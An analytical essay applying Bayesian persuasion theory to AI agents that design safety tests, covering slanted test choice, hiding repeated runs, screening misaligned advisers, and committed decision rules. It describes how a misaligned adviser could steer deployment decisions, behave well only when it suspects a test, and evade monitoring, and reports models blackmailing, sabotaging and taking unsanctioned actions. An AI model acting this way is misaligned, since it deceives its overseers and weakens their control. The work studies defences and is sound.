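# How a decision-maker can limit an AI adviser's power to choose the experiments

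## How an adviser can steer a decision by choosing the experiments

An AI company tests a new system for dangerous behaviour, and someone then decides from the results whether to deploy it. AI agents now do part of this testing. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the safety document for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software for evaluating it and to analyse the results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that designs, codes, runs and analyses tests of how often another model shows some behaviour, such as flattering its users. Of this agent's tests, 88% measure what they should. People sometimes keep more control over the choice of tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods against deception and nine other failures, but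 scored those methods on a set of benchmarks that the agents could not change.

Suppose an AI agent picks the safety tests for a new system, and its training has made its choices favor deployment, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. The agent announces each test, runs it as announced and reports the result truthfully. It can still influence the decision to deploy because it chooses which tests to run.

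In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list the judgement calls in automated red teaming, where one AI attacks another to find its failures: which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the tested system did, and how to present the results. They argue that honest errors in these calls could produce a badly misleading safety assessment, and they leave deliberate sabotage aside. Anthropic does identify the risk that a misaligned model could deliberately influence the infrastructure that measures it. The company judged this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, having found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. An adviser with a stake in the answer is therefore worth planning for, although nobody has shown that any particular system has such a stake.

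Economists developed the theory of this situation with lobbyists and prosecutors in mind. In their terms, the adviser, who designs the experiments and may want a particular decision, is the sender. The decision-maker, who sees the results and decides, is the receiver.

### The model of persuasion by experiment

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether an adviser can benefit from choosing what a perfectly rational person learns, when that person knows exactly why the adviser chose it. Their model has five steps.

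1. The adviser and the decision-maker start from the same prior, a probability that the system is safe.
2. The adviser chooses an experiment, and the decision-maker sees which one. An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each result in each state of the world: the chance that a safe system passes, say, and the chance that an unsafe one does.
3. The experiment yields a result, and the decision-maker learns it exactly as it came out.
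4. She updates her prior by Bayes's rule. Her new probability that the system is safe is her posterior.
5. She takes whichever action is best for her at that posterior.

Bayes's rule requires the decision-maker's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, to average to her prior. No test can raise her confidence on average, so if one possible result would raise it, another must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint on the adviser, because any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some experiment. The adviser therefore chooses the experiment that spreads her beliefs around that average in the way that best serves its own goals.

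"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation uncovered the whole truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

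### A deployment decision in numbers

The same structure fits the AI agent, with one change. Deploying an unsafe system costs much more than declining a safe one.

Suppose the decision-maker's prior probability that the system is safe is 0.3. Deploying a safe system is worth 1 to her, deploying an unsafe one is worth −9, and declining is worth 0. At a posterior of x, deployment has an expected value of x − 9(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.9. Her approval bar, the lowest posterior at which she approves, is therefore 0.9. With no evidence she declines, since deploying at 0.3 has an expected value of −6.

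The adviser can get her to deploy at most one third of the time. Whenever she deploys, her posterior is at least 0.9. If she deploys with probability d, those cases contribute at least 0.9 × d to her average posterior, which must be 0.3, so d cannot exceed one third. The adviser reaches this maximum only if a pass raises her posterior to exactly 0.9 and a fail lowers it to zero. The test that does this passes every safe system and one in 21 unsafe systems, or about 4.8%.

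Suppose there are 210 candidate systems, and the test passes all 63 safe ones and 7 of the 147 unsafe ones. The decision-maker deploys these 70 systems, a third of the total, and nine in ten of them are safe, exactly the share she requires. She gains 1 from each safe system and loses 9 on each unsafe one, so her gain of 63 is cancelled by a loss of 7 × 9 = 63. With a perfect test, she would have deployed only the 63 safe systems and gained 63, or 0.3 per candidate.

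A test can pass one unsafe system in 21 without any deliberate randomness. The adviser might choose a set of scenarios in which most unsafe systems misbehave and a few happen not to.

The table compares this test with some others. Its last column shows the value recovered, which is the share of the value of perfect information that the decision-maker gets.

| Experiment | Unsafe systems that pass | How often she deploys | Value to her per decision | Value recovered |
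|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | never | 0 | 0% |
| The adviser's best test | 1 in 21 (4.8%) | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
| A test with half as many false passes | 1 in 42 (2.4%) | 31.7% | 0.15 | 50% |
| A perfect test | none | 30% | 0.30 | 100% |

The second row is the persuasion benchmark, in which the adviser may choose any experiment and the decision-maker simply responds to the result. By replacing a perfect test with the one it prefers, the adviser raises the deployment rate by little more than three percentage points, but the decision-maker loses all the value of the evidence. The adviser's test still catches more than 95% of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one, so a reader who judged it by its accuracy would probably approve of it.

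The adviser gains from running the test because the decision-maker would otherwise decline. A fail leaves that decision unchanged, while a pass leads her to deploy. In general, when the prior is below the bar, the adviser's highest achievable probability of getting the decision it wants is the prior divided by the bar, which is 0.3/0.5 for the prosecutor and 0.3/0.9 here. When the prior is above the bar, the adviser does best to run a test that cannot change her mind. For example, if she already thought the system was 95% likely to be safe, she would deploy without evidence.

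The calculation assumes that she deploys at a posterior of exactly 0.9, where she is indifferent. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out when it matters how such ties are broken. It can matter a great deal, for instance when a judge is indifferent between two sentences and the prosecutor abhors one of them. In this example it doesn't, because the adviser can avoid the tie by choosing a slightly stricter test. A test that passes 4.7% of unsafe systems raises her posterior after a pass to just over 0.901 and lowers the deployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

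A small change in the adviser's preference can completely change which test it picks. Suppose the adviser shares the decision-maker's gains and losses in full but also collects a bonus for every deployment. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) calls such an adviser partially aligned. If the bonus is below 9, an unsafe deployment is a net loss to the adviser too, so it picks the perfect test. If the bonus is above 9, the adviser wants every system deployed and picks the test that leaves the decision-maker with nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow found a similar jump for a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. If the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the truth closely enough, the study reveals everything. Otherwise, the lobbyist commissions no study. A decision-maker who does not know the size of the bonus cannot tell whether it is above the threshold. Bergemann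 and colleagues show that if she just takes the best action after each result, she can in the worst case lose the entire value of full information, as she does in this example when the bonus is above 9.

### Why she is no worse off than with no evidence, and when she is

The adviser's test gains the decision-maker nothing, but it doesn't leave her worse off either. As Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) explain in *Resisting Persuasion*, she could always ignore the message and act on what she believed before. The test changes the type of mistake she makes. With no evidence, she turns away 63 safe systems in every 210 and forgoes a gain of 63. With the test, she turns away no safe systems but deploys 7 unsafe ones, and loses the same amount.

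People outside the company may not consider the two mistakes equivalent. The sum is zero only if the figure of 9 includes everyone's losses. If an unsafe deployment causes a loss of 20 once the public's share is counted, the adviser's test produces an average loss of about 0.37 per decision, compared with zero if no test were run.

Even on her own figures, the guarantee rests on three assumptions, and the example shows what happens when each one fails.

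The prior has to be right as well as shared. If one system in ten is safe but she believes three in ten are, a system that passes the same test is 70% likely to be safe. She thinks it is 90% likely to be safe, deploys it, and loses 0.29 per decision on average. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study advisers and decision-makers who start from different beliefs. One of their examples is a drug company that chooses which initial animal tests to perform.

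She also has to know the test's design. Suppose she believes that the test passes one in 21 unsafe systems, but it actually passes one in seven. Her true posterior after a pass is then 0.75, and she loses 0.6 per decision. In medicine, major journals help make designs known by considering a randomised trial only if its investigators registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite this practice as a good fit for their model. Knowing the design is harder with an AI agent's tests, because a decision-maker may read every line of a test's code and still not know how often an unsafe system would pass it.

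Finally, she has to update her beliefs correctly. A common mistake is to ignore the base rate and reason as though safe and unsafe systems were equally common. A decision-maker who does this will accept a test that passes one in nine unsafe systems. When a system passes that test, she thinks it is 90% likely to be safe, but the correct figure is 79%, and she loses 0.4 per decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, their limited rationality may be part of the reason.

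### Designing, misreporting and hiding

So far, the adviser has chosen a test and then reported honestly. Two other kinds of conduct are easy to confuse with this but call for different remedies.

An adviser misreports if it writes "pass" when the test result is "fail". If the decision-maker knows that it can do this freely, she learns nothing from a "pass", because an adviser that always wants deployment would always write it. Her estimate stays at 0.3 and she declines every time. The adviser therefore benefits from honest reporting, which raises the share of cases in which she deploys from zero to a third. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) connects this benefit to the randomness in the prosecutor's investigation. The prosecutor's best experiment flags some innocent defendants at random, and the prosecutor does better when bound to an experiment than when free to say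 anything; each of these facts implies the other. Audits that guarantee honest results don't stop the adviser from choosing a test that favours deployment, and they give the results the credibility the adviser needs to steer her that way.

Hiding means running an experiment and not reporting the result. The adviser gains nothing from this if the decision-maker knows which experiment it ran and can verify whatever it discloses, because she can treat silence as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the possible outcomes are then the same as under full reporting. Hiding can help the adviser when she doesn't know that an experiment was run. Suppose that each run of a test gives an unsafe system an independent one-in-21 chance of passing, and that the adviser runs it ten times and reports a single pass. An unsafe system will pass at least once 39% of the time. A decision-maker who believes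 there was only one run deploys at a true posterior of 0.53 and loses 2.1 per decision, far more than she could lose from the adviser's choice of design alone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with a rational decision-maker gives the adviser more than free choice of the experiment does, even if it allows lying or selective disclosure. The adviser can therefore exceed the persuasion benchmark only if the decision-maker makes mistakes.

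### What makes one experiment more informative than another

Most defences against steering try to get a more informative experiment out of the adviser. One experiment is more informative than another if the second can be produced by adding noise to the first's results or merging several of them into one, which economists call garbling. The noise can depend on the original result but on nothing else about the system. For example, suppose we roll a 21-sided die each time a perfect test returns "unsafe", and change the result to "pass" if the die lands on 1. This produces exactly the adviser's favourite test.

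The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that experiment A is a garbling of experiment B exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, in every decision problem, does at least as well with B as with A (as stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, 2026). A decision-maker can therefore prefer the ungarbled experiment whatever her stakes are.

Many pairs of tests, though, have no such ranking, which *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) attributes to the strict requirement that all decision-makers agree. For example, a stricter test than the adviser's might pass no unsafe system but only 80% of the safe ones. To the decision-maker in the example, this stricter test is worth 0.24 and the adviser's is worth nothing. If an unsafe deployment caused a loss of 1 instead of 9, the stricter test would still be worth 0.24, but the adviser's would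 be worth about 0.27. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so a demand for "the more informative test" would not settle which to run.

The theory applies even if the adviser can't run a perfect test, which matters because no real test reveals for certain whether an AI system is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow redefine the state of the world as the result of the best test the adviser could run, and the adviser then chooses how far to garble that result. "Perfect information" in the table likewise means the best evidence available. The decision-maker may not know how good that evidence is. Bergemann and colleagues model this with a set of feasible tests that the adviser knows but the decision-maker may not. Not knowing the set makes her position considerably harder, because she can't tell whether the adviser chose a weak test over a better one or had no better test to run.

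### Where the decision-maker can set a limit

In the basic model the adviser moves first and the decision-maker only reacts. She can change that at four places.

The decision-maker can fix her decision rule before the adviser picks a test, so that the adviser chooses knowing the rule. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this order of moves, and the rule may depend on both the test and its result. She can also choose the test herself or have it chosen by lottery. She can gather her own evidence. The adviser's best test leaves her indifferent between her options after a pass, so even a little more information at that point would help her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow observe about the judge in their example. Or she can restrict the list of tests the adviser may choose from.

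Value recovered measures how much each defence improves safety. A defence that halves the false passes of the adviser's test recovers 0.15 of the 0.30 at stake, or 50%. A defence that leaves the decision-maker indifferent between her options after every pass recovers nothing, however accurate the test is.

Human design work slows research, and the delay matters more when the rest of the work is automated. Anthropic says that test suites for four behaviours, covering 16 leading models, took only a few days from conception to completion with its test generator Bloom. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a Claude model needed 24 minutes to review a section of the company's own risk report against internal records. If people spent two weeks designing each suite, that work would take up most of a schedule like Bloom's, whereas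 two weeks would be a modest addition to a clinical trial.

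## The view that the adviser, not its experiments, should be the target

A judge cannot change a prosecutor's ambitions, so economists who study persuasion take the adviser's preference as fixed and ask how the decision-maker should respond to it. But an AI company chooses the data, rewards and written principles that shape its adviser, and can retrain the adviser if it leans towards deployment. Rules about which experiments the adviser may run would limit the effects of that leaning but not remove it.

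### Choosing what the adviser is after

Retraining can help the decision-maker a great deal even if it is imperfect. The partially aligned adviser changes its choice of test when its bonus for each deployment passes 9. Training that cut the bonus from 12 to 8 would therefore give her all of the value of perfect information instead of none, without any rule about tests. Cutting it from 20 to 10 would gain her nothing, because the bonus would still be above 9.

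A company could also reward the adviser for informing people. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the adviser reveals everything if its payoff is a convex function of the decision-maker's posterior, meaning that the graph curves upwards and extreme beliefs give the adviser a higher payoff on average than moderate ones. If the graph curves downwards, the adviser reveals nothing.

Suppose the adviser's reward is the square of the distance between the decision-maker's posterior and her prior of 0.3. The test that passes one unsafe system in 21 moves her posterior to 0.9 a third of the time and to zero otherwise, for an average reward of 0.18. A perfect test moves it to 1 or to zero, for an average reward of 0.21, so the adviser now prefers the perfect test.

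The adviser gets this reward for any change in her beliefs, justified or not. In the model, every change is justified because she always updates correctly. A real decision-maker can become too confident, and the adviser would then be rewarded for her mistake. A company could reward accuracy instead, but then someone would have to find out later whether each system was safe. An AI also may not end up pursuing the reward its developers used in training.

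*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) outlines a four-step approach to that last problem. It begins with getting an AI to follow instructions on "safe inputs", meaning situations where rogue behaviour could not succeed. The eventual aim is for the AI to behave well in situations where rogue behaviour could succeed.

### What limits cost when the adviser means well

A decision-maker who understands a slanted test is no worse off with it than with no evidence. The only benefit of limiting an adviser's experiments is therefore that she may gain something she would otherwise miss. If the adviser means well, the limit can instead prevent experiments that would have helped her.

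Suppose a rule requires every adviser to use one fixed test, which passes one unsafe system in 42. That test is worth 0.15 per decision to the decision-maker, whoever runs it. Without the rule, a well-meaning adviser would run the perfect test, worth 0.30, and a misaligned one would run the test it prefers, worth nothing. The rule therefore helps only if the adviser is more likely than not to be misaligned. At a 20% chance of misalignment, the decision-maker expects 0.24 without the rule and 0.15 with it.

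So the case for working on the adviser depends on how well anyone can estimate that chance. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader of a textbook can check its claims or ask who wrote it and how. People usually have decent evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, which would make checking the work itself more important.

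### Screening an adviser that cannot tell tests from real work

A decision-maker can get evidence about an adviser by watching what it does when it doesn't know whether anything is at stake. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyze what this could achieve. Their AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the decision-maker knows only the probability of each. She runs simulated tasks, observes the AI's action in each, and then decides whether to give it the real task. In every task it can take a good action, which she wants, or a bad action, which a misaligned AI prefers. She cannot punish it or restrict its options. If she decides not to use it, everyone gets a payoff of zero.

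An AI that knows when it is being tested will behave well in tests whatever its type, which makes the tests worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the AI has imperfect recall, meaning it remembers none of its earlier tasks and cannot distinguish a simulated task from the real one, so it has to behave well with the same probability every time.

A misaligned AI then does best by sometimes taking the good action and sometimes the bad one. If it always took the bad action, it would fail the tests and never get the real task. Always taking the good action would get it the real task, but it would then be taking the action that serves its goals least. This mixing helps the decision-maker in two ways. Some misaligned AIs take the bad action during a test, and she rejects them (the screening effect). Those that get through still behave well some of the time in real work (the disciplining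 effect).

Suppose a misaligned AI gains R from the bad action in real work and loses 1 from the good one. If the decision-maker requires good behaviour in all N tests, and the AI behaves well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]. This payoff is highest when p is N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). More tests therefore make the AI behave well more often in each, but they also give it more chances to fail, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first. As N grows, the share of misaligned AIs that pass every test falls to zero.

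The table applies this to an adviser, using the stakes from the deployment example. Good work is worth 1 to the decision-maker, bad work is worth −9, and the adviser has a 30% chance of being aligned. R is 1. Value recovered is relative to the value of knowing the adviser's type for certain.

| Tests | How often a misaligned adviser behaves well | Misaligned advisers that pass every test | Value recovered |
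|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% (she declines anyway) |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 35% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 86% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 0.04% | over 99% |

An adviser with more to gain is more patient. If R is 9, 13% of misaligned advisers survive ten tests and about 5% survive twenty.

When R is larger still, she can do better than screening. At R = 19, a misaligned adviser would agree to behave well up to 95% of the time in exchange for real work, and she benefits as long as it does so more than 90% of the time. By promising to use any adviser whose share of good actions exceeds a cut-off just under 95%, she could earn close to 0.65 per decision, compared with 0.30 from perfect screening. Unlike screening, this requires commitment, meaning that she binds herself to a rule she may later wish to break. Without commitment, if a misaligned adviser was worth using, she would use it whatever its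 test results, so it would stop behaving well.

Imperfect recall is harder to do without. The decision-maker could instead let the adviser remember everything and draw the number of tests by lottery. If she can commit to this plan, it works just as well in the limit. But in the last task the lottery allows, a misaligned adviser knows that the work is real and takes the bad action. A decision-maker who cannot commit foresees this, and Chen and colleagues show that her tests then gain her nothing over acting on her prior.

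The adviser may also pick up clues about whether a task is real or a test. Screening is still perfect in the limit, however accurate the clues are, as long as every clue the adviser might see in real work also appears in tests with some minimum frequency.

Chen and colleagues say that the scheme suits tasks that people can simulate convincingly and grade reliably. Experiment design is an awkward fit because the good action would be to propose the most informative test available, and a decision-maker who doesn't know the feasible tests can't recognise it. She could try each proposal on systems that she already knows to be unsafe, but she would need 62 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false pass from a test that wrongly passes one in 21 unsafe systems. And if graders wrongly mark down 5% of good proposals, even an aligned adviser has only a 60% chance of a clean record over ten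 tests.

### Whether alignment training carries over

The best recent evidence for targeting the adviser comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered that rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and roughly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

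A much smaller dataset did equally well without putting the AI in any such dilemma. In it, a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. The model trained on this advice also scored best overall on a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned something broader than how to pass one test.

Direct training on the dilemmas did not improve results on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A company that trained its adviser on the screening tasks would create the same problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the whole industry has this problem, because companies report scores on alignment benchmarks and it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

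None of the three dilemmas resembles an honest choice between tests. A model that would never blackmail anyone might still tend to pick scenarios in which most systems do well. Kutasov and colleagues also worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and they say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in situations they did not test.

Their success also depended on details. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the company's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that the models could adopt different values, depending on documents they had seen earlier. Developers can clearly influence what an AI values, but the same training can affect different models differently.

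Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that training can carry over when people choose the data well. A decision-maker needs to know whether the training carried over in her adviser.

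### Whether anyone can confirm that it worked

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assesses this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance that rests on limited capabilities will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers also relied solely on Anthropic's report, so an interested party had selected their evidence.

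Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

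That awareness is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is compatible with the screening model, in which the AI always thinks it might be in a test. If Mythos 5.2 is equally suspicious during real work, its suspicion should make it behave well there too. But if it is suspicious mainly in tests, they are less likely to expose misbehaviour. Suppose a misaligned adviser behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it suspects 96% of tests, the decision-maker needs 149 tests for a 95% chance of catching it, compared with five if it suspects none.

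Reading the adviser's reasoning might settle what its goals are, but this source of evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

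### When work on the adviser can replace limits

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) examines when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision. If a limit on experiments leaves the decision-maker worse off by C with a well-meaning adviser and better off by B with a misaligned one, the limit is worthwhile whenever the chance of misalignment exceeds C/(B + C). The fixed test above has a threshold of 50%. A lighter rule with a loss of 0.01 and a gain of 0.15 would have a threshold of about 6%.

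Alignment work can replace a limit if it brings the chance of misalignment below that threshold and she has good evidence of this. This is most plausible for burdensome limits on routine research, where people can grade the adviser's choices against known answers and reverse bad decisions. For a rare and irreversible deployment, B is large and the threshold is low, and the 2026 evidence doesn't justify enough confidence in any adviser to drop a limit that imposes little burden. In that case, better training makes the limit less likely to be needed, and the limit covers cases where training failed. Limits matter most for experiments that assess the adviser itself, because a slanted choice of those experiments would distort the estimate she relies on when deciding whether to relax any other limit.

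## The view that the decision rule should be fixed in advance

A decision-maker who can't confirm her adviser's goals can still let it choose the tests if she first tells it how she will respond to the results. In the persuasion benchmark, the adviser designs its test around her approval bar of 0.9 because it knows she will deploy whenever her posterior reaches that level. If she announces a higher bar and keeps to it, the adviser needs a better test to get any deployments.

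Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, distinguish two advantages that the adviser has in the standard model. The adviser controls the information, and it moves first, so the decision-maker can only accept or reject the test it offers. They attribute most of the adviser's leverage to moving first, an advantage the decision-maker can remove by committing to a rule before the adviser designs a test.

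### Announcing a higher bar

Suppose she announces a bar of 0.97. The adviser still maximizes deployments, so it passes every safe system, but it can now pass only one unsafe system in 75 instead of one in 21. In every 210 candidates, about two unsafe systems get through instead of seven. She deploys 30.9% of the time, and each deployment is worth 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 to her on average. Her average payoff is therefore about 0.22 per decision, out of a possible 0.30.

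By the same calculation, a bar b between 0.9 and 1 is worth 3 − 2.7/b to her, which rises from 0 at 0.9 to the full 0.30 at 1. She would therefore set the bar at 1 if she knew the adviser could run a perfect test. But suppose the best feasible test still passes one in 44 unsafe systems, so that a pass raises her posterior only to 0.95 and the test is worth 0.16 to her. If she has set the bar at 0.97, no test the adviser can run will reach it, so she never deploys and gets nothing. A bar of 0.95 would have secured 0.16 whether or not a perfect test was available.

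She also has to mean it. Refusing the adviser's favourite test costs her nothing, because a pass leaves her indifferent. Refusing a system at a posterior of 0.95 costs her an expected gain of 0.5, and an adviser that expects her to give in will not bother with the better test. (Whether people keep such commitments is an empirical question for a later section.)

### Drawing the bar at random

The decision-maker can avoid guessing which tests are feasible by keeping her deployment threshold secret. Suppose she picks it uniformly at random between 0.9 and 1, and the adviser knows the range but not the number she picked. A posterior of 0.95 then leads to deployment half the time, and any posterior x in that range leads to deployment with probability 10x − 9.

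The adviser can produce a posterior of x for a share 0.3/x of systems, so the overall chance of deployment is 0.3/x × (10x − 9). This is largest when x is 1, so the adviser runs the perfect test, and the decision-maker deploys every safe system and gets the full 0.30. If the best feasible test reaches a posterior of only 0.95, the adviser runs that one. Her bar is low enough half the time, so she gets half of 0.16, or about 0.08. That is less than she would have got from a well-chosen announced bar, but more than the zero she got from a bar of 0.97.

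This works because 10x − 9 is also her expected gain from deploying at a posterior of x. An adviser whose only goal is deployment therefore ranks any tests available to it exactly as she would, by their value to her. But she turns down many systems she would like to deploy; at a posterior of 0.92, for example, she deploys only one time in five.

The decision-maker has to draw a new secret bar for each decision, since an adviser could work out a fixed one from her past approvals. Secrecy also makes it easy for her to cheat. If she draws 0.97 and then sees a posterior of 0.95, she can deploy and claim that she drew 0.94. Giving the number to a third party beforehand would prevent this.

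### Paying to approve

Tsakas and colleagues study a decision-maker who creates a penalty for herself if she approves. In their example, a politician publicly promises to end an industry's tax break, and the industry's lobbyists then commission a study. She can still keep the tax break if the study supports it, but breaking her promise will damage her credibility.

In the deployment example, a cost of 0.70 per deployment moves her break-even posterior from 0.9 to 0.97. The adviser responds with the same test it would use if she announced a bar of 0.97. But each deployment now brings her 0.70 and costs her 0.70, so she gains nothing. Tsakas and colleagues prove that, for any fixed cost that still leaves persuasion possible, the test becomes more informative but the cost exactly cancels the value of the extra information.

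The adviser runs the same test whether the decision-maker announces a higher bar or bears a cost. With the announced bar, the decision-maker keeps the gain of 0.22 but has to resist deploying at 0.95. With the cost, she would rather decline at 0.95, which makes her refusal credible, but she loses the whole 0.22.

The politician might also earn some credit for keeping her promise. Tsakas and colleagues show that she is then better off by exactly the value of that credit. But she could have earned the same credit by declining every time, so the evidence is still worth nothing extra to her.

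A random cost does help, because the adviser has to design its test before anyone knows the cost, and the decision-maker learns it before she decides. Tsakas and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask for legal advice on whether she may grant the industry's request. If the advice is unfavourable, granting the request will be expensive.

For the stakes in this example, the best lottery with two outcomes imposes a cost of 1 with a probability of 10% and no cost otherwise. The adviser can run its old test, which persuades the decision-maker only when there is no cost and so leads to deployment 0.9 × 1/3 = 30% of the time. Or it can run a perfect test, which persuades her even when the cost is 1 and also leads to deployment 30% of the time. If the chance of a cost is even slightly higher than 10%, the adviser prefers the perfect test. She then gains 1 from each safe system when there is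 no cost and breaks even when the cost is 1, for an average of about 0.27. The best lottery of any kind also has no cost 90% of the time, but otherwise draws the cost uniformly between 0 and 1, which raises her average to 0.285.

These results assume that the adviser can run any test. If the best feasible test reaches only 0.95, no feasible test can persuade her when the cost is 1. The adviser then returns to its old test, which is designed for the other 90% of cases, and she gains nothing from the two-outcome lottery.

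### When she knows neither the adviser's bias nor its tests

All these rules assume that the adviser wants deployment, but it might not. A company that penalised its adviser after every incident could end up with one that leans against deployment. Bergemann and colleagues ask what rule a decision-maker should commit to when she doesn't know which way the adviser leans, how strongly, or what tests it can run.

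Bergemann and colleagues assume that the adviser is partially aligned, meaning it shares the decision-maker's payoff but also gets a bonus. The bonus can be of any size and can favour either decision, but it depends only on the decision. This excludes an adviser that gets a bonus only for unsafe deployments. They think that some AI agents fit this assumption, because training on human feedback can reward agreeable or approving answers whatever the facts are.

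If the decision-maker knew the adviser's bias and which tests were feasible, she could get the full benefit of the best feasible test with a rule that economists call "shoot-the-agent". She names that test and promises to respond sensibly to its results. If the adviser runs any other test, she makes the decision it likes least. In the example, she would commit to declining deployment, whatever the result, unless the adviser runs the perfect test. An adviser that wants deployments would comply, because the perfect test gives it a 30% chance of one and every other test gives it none.

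The rule fails badly if she is wrong about whether a perfect test exists or about which decision the adviser prefers. If no perfect test exists, she declines every time, and forgoes 0.16 if a test reaching 0.95 was available. If the adviser prefers that she decline, her threat to decline gives it a reason to run some other test. To deter that adviser, she would have to threaten to deploy regardless of the results, and carrying out that threat would lose her 6 per decision on average.

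Bergemann and colleagues judge decision rules by their worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the decision-maker gets and what she could have got had she known the adviser's bias and tests. They split regret into two parts. Decision loss is what she gives up by following her rule instead of taking the best action, assuming the adviser runs the best feasible test. Agency loss is what she gives up because her rule leads the adviser to run a different test.

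A decision-maker who simply responds to each result has no decision loss, but her agency loss can be the full 0.30. If she announces a bar of 0.97, her loss depends on which tests are feasible. She has an agency loss of 0.08 if a perfect test is available and the adviser wants deployment, and a decision loss of 0.16 if the best test reaches only 0.95.

### Why a quota removes the adviser's reason to steer

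Bergemann and colleagues prove that the decision-maker should use a quota rule to eliminate agency loss entirely, rather than trade it off against the other kind of loss. She fixes in advance how often she will deploy, and uses the evidence only to choose which systems to deploy.

Suppose the quota is 30% and the adviser gets a bonus of 12 for each deployment. Its expected bonus is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 whichever test it runs. Only the part of its payoff that it shares with the decision-maker still depends on the test, so it picks the test that is best for her under the quota. The same holds for a bonus of any size and for an adviser that prefers not to deploy.

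A quota of 30% is ideal if a perfect test is available, since the decision-maker then deploys all the safe systems and no others. If the adviser has no informative test, the same quota makes her deploy 30% of systems blindly, at an average loss of 6 each, or 1.8 per decision. Since she doesn't know which situation she is in, she needs a much lower quota.

With a quota of q, she misses out on 0.3 − q if a perfect test is available and loses 6q if no informative test is available. These are the two worst cases, and the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.3/7, which is about 4.3%, or nine systems in every 210. With a perfect test, all nine are safe, but she forgoes 54 other safe ones. With no information, the nine contain 2.7 safe systems and 6.3 unsafe ones on average, and she loses 54. Either way, her regret is 54/210, or about 0.26 per decision, compared with 0.30 if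 she responds to each result or always declines.

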